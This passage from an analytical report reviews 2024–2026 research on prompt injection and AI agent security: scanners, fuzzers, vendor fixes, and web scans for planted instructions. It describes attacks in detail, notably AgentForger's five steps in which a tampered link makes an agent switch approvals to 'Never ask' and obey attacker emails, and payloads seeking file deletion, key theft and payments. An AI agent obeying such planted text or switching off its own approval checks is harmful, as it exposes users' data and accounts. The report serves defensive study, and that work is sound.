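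Sanitisers can also hide flaws, because a tool stops tracing data at any check it treats as a sanitiser, whether or not the check works. In August, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.2 adds Swift 6.3.3 and Kotlin 2.4.10 support* (2026) reported that CodeQL no longer treats three operations as sanitisers. One was a Java function that extracts a file's name but leaves ".." in place, which an attacker can use to reach another folder.

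The same problem affects checks on addresses. LibreChat and markdownify-mcp both had a function that refused private addresses, and a scanner that accepted the function as a sanitiser would have passed both programs. CodeQL 2.26.0 included an experimental JavaScript query that looks for checks that reject private IPv4 addresses but miss the same addresses inside IPv6 ones. Researchers found this kind of error in LibreChat. The query does not run by default, and it would not detect a check that ignores DNS or redirects.

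Measuring a linter's recall requires a collection of known flaws. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* provides 116 of them, in applications that use language models and in the software around them. Its experiments tested whether models could repair the flaws. Running each linter on the vulnerable and repaired versions would show which flaws it misses and whether it stops reporting a flaw once it is fixed.

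A team can run a similar test on a small scale before it relies on a scanner. It can write the nine-line program in its own language, with its own libraries, and check whether the scanner reports lines 4 and 7, then repair both lines and scan again.

### LLMSmith and AgentFuzz

Researchers were looking for dangerous uses of model output before these products existed. Moia and colleagues describe LLMSmith, a tool from a 2024 paper by Liu, Deng and colleagues, which analyses the source code of LLM systems for flaws that let an attacker run code on the server. Attackers typically do this through a toolkit that asks a model to write a short program and then runs it.

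*A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) gives early results that appear to come from the same project. The researchers found 13 vulnerabilities in six toolkits, 12 of which allowed an attacker to run code. They also tested 51 applications and found flaws in 17, and 16 of those applications let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Because the researchers chose which applications to test, and developers then had little experience with these toolkits, the proportion is not a reliable estimate for current software.

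AgentFuzz found the flaws that received the 23 CVE numbers in *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (USENIX Security 2025). It is a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for faults. It looks for untrusted text that reaches a dangerous function in an agent. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) applies fuzzing to flaws that involve several of an agent's tools.

Fuzzers and linters fail in different ways. A fuzzer's finding includes an input that triggered the flaw, so the developer doesn't have to argue about whether the path is real. But if the model refuses to make the right tool call during the test, the fuzzer misses the flaw behind that call. An attacker who words the request better, or a later switch to a more compliant model, could expose it. A linter that treats model output as untrusted would report line 7 of the shop's program whether or not the model refuses.

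## What changed in engineering practice

Vendors fixed most of the products in which researchers found flaws in late 2025. It is harder to tell whether the research changed how other developers build software, because many of the checklists and linters from the same period might have appeared without it.

| Date | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2024 | Checklist | OWASP's LLM list, 2025 edition, ranks prompt injection first |
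| Early August 2025 | Repair | OpenAI stops ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses, after ShadowLeak |
| 11 September 2025 | Repair | VS Code makes its assistant ask before editing certain settings files |
| 7 October 2025 | Repair | AWS describes its changes to Amazon Q and Kiro |
| October 2025 | Research | Nasr and colleagues defeat 12 published defences |
| October 2025 | Linter | AWS lists a detector for programs that trust a model's output |
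| 5 November 2025 | Disclosure | Tenable publishes seven findings on ChatGPT |
| November 2025 | Disclosure | Krut describes the SSRF flaw in ChatGPT's custom GPT Actions |
| November 2025 | Checklist | OWASP's draft web list moves SSRF into Broken Access Control |
| 29 November 2025 | Disclosure | The first of LibreChat's five SSRF records appears, with a fix |
| December 2025 | Disclosure | Marzouk publishes IDEsaster, and Aikido publishes PromptPwnd |
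| 9 December 2025 | Checklist | OWASP publishes its list for agents |
| 13 December 2025 (probable) | Linter | Peretz releases his ESLint plugin |
| 16 December 2025 | Repair | OpenAI closes the ZombieAgent leak |
| January 2026 | Disclosure | BlueRock describes the MarkItDown flaw, which Microsoft does not consider a significant risk |
| 28 January 2026 | Repair | OpenAI describes its index of public web addresses |
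| 5 February 2026 | Linter | CodeQL gains an experimental prompt-injection query for Python |
| February 2026 | Disclosure | Pluto Security describes the mcp-atlassian flaws, which version 0.17.0 fixes |
| 8 July 2026 | Linter | CodeQL gains a prompt-injection query that runs by default, for JavaScript and TypeScript |
| 3 August 2026 | Checklist | OWASP's LLM list, 2026 edition, keeps prompt injection first |

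A fix that predates a publication may still result from the research, because researchers usually report a flaw privately before they publish it. AWS changed Amazon Q and Kiro in July and August 2025, months before Marzouk published IDEsaster, but thanked him in its October advisory.

### Three tests of influence

A change is more likely to have resulted from the research if it came afterwards, if the people who made it cite the research, and if they had not started working on it before the research appeared.

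| Change | Did it follow the research? | Do its makers cite the research? | Was the work already under way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs to the named products | Yes | Sometimes | No sign of it |
| OpenAI's index of public addresses | Yes | A later post reproduces Radware's email without naming Radware | Partly: the url_safe check dates from 2023 |
| CodeQL's Python query | Yes, closely | No | Possibly: the first code dates from 12 December 2025 |
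| CodeQL's JavaScript query | Yes | No | Yes: it continues the work on the Python query |
| Peretz's ESLint plugin | Yes, if its changelog gives the wrong year | It cites OWASP's list for agents | Unknown |

The research's effect on engineering practice is clearest in the fixes, which match the reported flaws so closely that a citation is hardly needed to show the connection. For example, OpenAI's rule against altering URLs blocked exactly the step that ShadowLeak depended on.

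OWASP's lists are much weaker evidence. Prompt injection was already first on the LLM list a year before the wave and stayed there afterwards. SSRF's entry in the web list changed during the wave, but OWASP had hoped to merge such narrow entries since 2021.

The research's influence on CodeQL is harder to judge. The earliest commits in mbaluda's pull request date from three days after OWASP published its list for agents and four days after the NCSC's warning about prompt injection. That timing fits a response to the research, but programmers usually plan a query before they write it, so the work may have begun earlier. GitHub also had other reasons to build one. AWS already offered a related detector, and prompt injection had had its own CWE number since late 2024. GitHub tags the JavaScript query with that number. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.24.1* (2026) and *CodeQL 2.26.0* (2026) cite no research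 on prompt injection.

It is also unclear what prompted CodeQL's experimental query for faulty address checks, since GitHub does not say. GitHub released it 103 days after the public record of LibreChat's hexadecimal flaw appeared, and the query looks for that kind of error, but the mistake also occurs in software without AI.

Large vendors were also working on prompt injection before the disclosures of late 2025. Google (2025) warned in June that hidden instructions in emails, documents and calendar invitations could make an AI system send out a user's data. The disclosures may have sped up this work.

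### The wrong year in the ESLint plugin's changelog

ESLint Interlace's *Changelog*, on the website for Peretz's plugins, appears to give the wrong date, 13 December 2024, for the first version of the Vercel plugin. That date would place the plugin before almost all the research it might have drawn on. The same entries label the plugin's rules with codes such as ASI01 and ASI02, which come from OWASP's list for agents, published in December 2025. They also list support for version 5 of Vercel's toolkit, which Vercel released in mid-2025.

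The year should probably be 2025. *Hardening AI Agents* (Peretz, 2025), a series of articles about the plugin, begins on 19 December 2025. Snyk's *eslint-plugin-secure-coding vulnerabilities* lists versions of a sibling plugin published between 12 and 21 December 2025, and Ecosyste.ms' *@interlace/eslint-devkit* dates the first release of the toolkit behind Peretz's plugins to about the same time. The registry dates are indirect evidence because they concern related packages, but all of these dates are consistent with a first release on 13 December 2025, four days after OWASP published its list.

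Peretz probably did respond to OWASP's list, though not very deeply. He dated three versions of the plugin to the same day, and between the first two he raised the number of OWASP categories he claimed it covered from five to nine. The exception is ASI06, which concerns attackers who plant false information in an agent's stored memory or context. His explanation, reproduced on Pkg Stats, calls this category "Memory Corruption" and says that JavaScript is not vulnerable because the language prevents errors such as buffer overflows. But an agent written in JavaScript is as vulnerable to planted information as any other.

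### How many projects use the linters

A default setting can reach far more projects than a tool each team has to find and install. CodeQL's JavaScript query automatically reached github.com users who were already using the default suite. Companies that run GitHub on their own servers have to wait for a later release or upgrade CodeQL themselves, according to GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026).

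GitHub does not say how many projects run the query, how many alerts it has raised or how many of those alerts developers have fixed. The query is one of 497 security queries in the default suite across all languages, so a team may not notice it until it raises an alert. The Python query is available, but teams have to add it themselves, and it is not known whether any have.

The same is true of Peretz's plugin, since Pkg Stats lists its version and rules but no downloads. His plugin for general security gives a rough idea of scale, with 1,112 downloads in a month in early 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms' *eslint-plugin-secure-coding*. The best-known security plugin for ESLint had 1.9 million downloads a week by June, according to Snyk's *eslint-plugin-security*. That is about 8 million a month, more than 7,000 times as many as Peretz's general security plugin.

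Peretz claims more than 1.25 million downloads on DEV Community, but that total covers 77 packages. Downloads also overstate the number of users, because a build server may download a package again for each job, and one installation can count several times if packages depend on one another.

According to a headline on the same profile, Peretz checked 14 public projects that use AI toolkits and found that 12 made a model call with no limit on the length of the reply. Such a limit mainly controls cost and does little against prompt injection. But his plugin warns by default when the limit is missing, so most of those projects had probably either not run the plugin or ignored its warning. Peretz chose the projects himself, and 14 are too few to represent the field.

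None of these figures comes from a survey of development teams. A useful survey would record whether a team's scanner covers its AI code and what the team did about the last alert.

### What Google found on the public web

Attackers' behavior might change if developers became much better at building AI applications, or if attackers became much more interested in those applications. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections on ordinary websites, using Common Crawl, a public archive that stores a snapshot of 2–3 billion web pages each month.

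Google first searched for well-known phrases, such as variations on "ignore … instructions". Its Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage by its purpose and by whether it belonged to the page around it. Finally, people checked the results. The last two stages were necessary because most pages that contain an injection are articles about prompt injection.

Much of what remained was not malicious. Some authors hid jokes that told an AI assistant to change its tone, while others asked assistants to add useful context to summaries. Businesses tried to make assistants recommend them over their competitors. To deter AI readers, one website sent them to a page that never finished loading.

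Google found only a few attempts to steal data and several to delete a user's files, mostly by individuals who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. It did not find significant use of the exfiltration prompts that researchers had published in 2025. This suggests that attackers had not used the research on public websites on a large scale by February 2026, which is relevant to the debate over disclosure.

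The number of malicious injections still rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This percentage is hard to interpret because Google does not give the counts behind it. Chance could easily produce a rise from 25 pages to 33, but would be a much less likely explanation for a rise from 2,500 to 3,300.

The method is also better at finding crude attacks. An injection that reads like an ordinary business message, as EchoLeak's did, need not contain the phrases Google searched for. EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the main version of ZombieAgent also arrived by email, which Common Crawl does not collect. Google acknowledges that its search could miss unusual wording and that it leaves out most social media. The result is good evidence about obvious injections on public pages, but little evidence about targeted attacks on companies.

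### Forcepoint's ten payloads

The security company Forcepoint also found malicious instructions on live websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten payloads, some of them fairly harmless. One falsely claimed that the copyright owner had forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page. Another told the model to credit a particular person with the page's content and recommend him for consulting work.

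Others could have done serious damage. One tried to make a coding assistant delete files, and another asked for a secret API key. A third gave an agent complete instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani thinks that level of detail suggests the author wanted the payment to go through immediately and wasn't just testing.

His inference about intent is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the attacks succeeded. Infosecurity Magazine reports no victim of any of the ten payloads, and a similar payment scam failed against most models in Zscaler's test. Sewani also points out that the harm depends on the agent's permissions, and that an assistant limited to summarising pages is a low-risk target.

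Ten examples can't show how common such pages are without a total to compare them with. Some may also be pages that Google found, because the typical opening phrases Forcepoint lists closely resemble the ones Google searched for.

Criminals may now be investing more in indirect prompt injection. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for it, which is consistent with Google's April forecast that attacks would grow in scale and sophistication.

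### The July 2026 attacks on agents

In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams that broke AI agents in different ways within about ten days in July. One attack used poisoned memory. Another, by Manifold Security, affected Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension.

The extension has nine built-in tasks, some of which read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or Calendar. It waits for the user to click before starting a task, but it did not check that a person had made the click, so any other extension in the same browser could fake one with six lines of code. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking" mode, because Claude then read the data without any visible sign.

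Like Krut's attack on ChatGPT, this attack exploits ordinary code that trusted an input an attacker could forge. Neither attack depends on deceiving the model, which in this case received what looked like a genuine request. The victim must already have installed a malicious extension, but that extension need not have permission to read the victim's mail.

Researchers carried out these attacks to demonstrate the flaws. Four publications in ten days therefore show that researchers could still find the flaws in mid-2026, but do not show that criminals had started to exploit them.

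### AgentForger

Zenity Labs found a more powerful attack in OpenAI's Workspace Agents, which let employees build agents that work with company accounts. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes how one click on a link could create an agent that followed an attacker's instructions. Zenity named the attack AgentForger and regards it as a form of cross-site request forgery.

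The link led to the genuine ChatGPT website, and its address contained a set of instructions. The attack then went through five steps:

1. The page for building agents placed the instructions in the prompt box and submitted them, without waiting for the user.
2. The builder created an agent and connected it to services that the employee had already authorised, such as Outlook or Slack. No new permission request appeared.
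3. Following the same instructions, the builder changed every approval setting to "Never ask".
4. It started the agent in preview mode, which used the employee's real accounts.
5. It scheduled the agent to run every five minutes. On each run, the agent looked for new emails from the attacker, carried out the tasks in them and sent back the results.

The employee did not have to click again or reopen ChatGPT. In Zenity's tests, the agent found a database password in Slack, a document about a planned merger, and a file listing employees' pay. It also sent colleagues a link to a fake login page from the employee's own Teams account.

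Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later by removing the part of the address that carried the instructions. OpenAI had taken 81 days to fix ZombieAgent. The faster fix is encouraging, but the two are not quite comparable, since removing one feature from a page is much easier than limiting which links ChatGPT may open.

Zenity says the flaw left every organisation that used Workspace Agents with authorised connections exposed. The Decoder reports no attack on any of them.

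Researchers had already exposed both of the main weaknesses behind AgentForger. After Tenable's findings, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT links that submitted a prompt automatically, but it did not find the same problem in its agent builder, which still accepted them. OpenAI introduced the builder in 2025, so this flaw may have been an old oversight rather than a new mistake. Embrace The Red had also shown in 2025 that Kiro could change its own settings, yet in OpenAI's builder a single untrusted text could still both request an action and switch off the approval for it.

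### Why reports can increase when software is not getting worse

Three quantities affect how many flaws researchers report in a year. If *n* is the number of AI applications, *f* is the average number of flaws in each, and *s* is the share of those flaws that researchers find and publish, then:

reports = n × f × s

Suppose the number of applications grows by half and researchers become twice as likely to find each flaw, while developers reduce the flaws in each application by a quarter. The number of reports would then be 1.5 × 2 × 0.75 = 2.25 times as high, even though the average application had become safer.

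Between 2025 and 2026, companies probably deployed more agents, and researchers probably had new reasons to examine them, including published techniques that they could try on other products. Reporting habits probably changed too. AWS, for example, published several CVEs for Kiro and Amazon Q in 2026, after fixing an earlier Kiro flaw without publishing a CVE. The number of CVEs would therefore rise even if the products had the same number of flaws.

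Increases in attack counts are also hard to interpret. More criminals may be trying, the same number may be trying more often because agents can now make payments, or defenders may have started to look. A new interest among defenders is less likely to explain Google's 32% figure than a count of news reports, because Google repeated the same scan on different snapshots. But the figure measures how much malicious text people publish. A website's owner can add a hidden sentence in minutes, and it may never deceive an agent.

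### Two readings of the evidence

On an optimistic reading, practice is improving from a low base. Unlike in 2025, a developer who puts a customer's text in a system prompt may now get a warning, even if they have never heard of prompt injection. OpenAI has replaced a narrow rule about altered addresses with a broader check on links. AWS has started to treat some dangerous project files as flaws in its own products, even when the user has agreed to trust the project. Models have become better at resisting crude injections, which the attackers whose pages Google found were still using.

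On the other reading, the new tools record the problem without reducing it. A team could fix every alert from CodeQL's default query and remain open to all four attacks. That query checks for user text in a system prompt, but EchoLeak and ShadowLeak began with retrieved emails, and the Claude for Chrome attack began with a forged click. In AgentForger, the untrusted text arrived as though the user had typed it, and the query that covers user prompts is not in the default suite.

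False alarms could make the tools even less useful. According to the title of another article by Peretz, his credential rule flagged 842 secrets in Vercel's AI toolkit when there were none. Developers who encounter a rule like that may turn it off, along with others that work.

Google does not expect a permanent fix for indirect prompt injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that it is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". If he is right, new attacks can keep appearing even against well-engineered systems, and a better measure of the engineering is how much each successful attack can reach. By that measure AgentForger was a bad result, because one click gave an attacker access to every service the employee had connected.

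The hopeful reading fits the largest vendors best, since they have staff to handle reports and can update their own servers for everyone at once. It fits small projects less well. For example, the developer of markdownify-mcp wrote a fix that did not reach people who installed the package in the usual way, and no default GitHub setting would have delivered it to them.

Repeating BlueRock's scan of more than 7,000 MCP servers with the same method would help decide between the two readings. If fewer of the original servers now fetch any address they are given, their developers have probably fixed them. If servers written since January 2026 also do better than the originals did in the first scan, developers now seem to be avoiding the mistake from the start.
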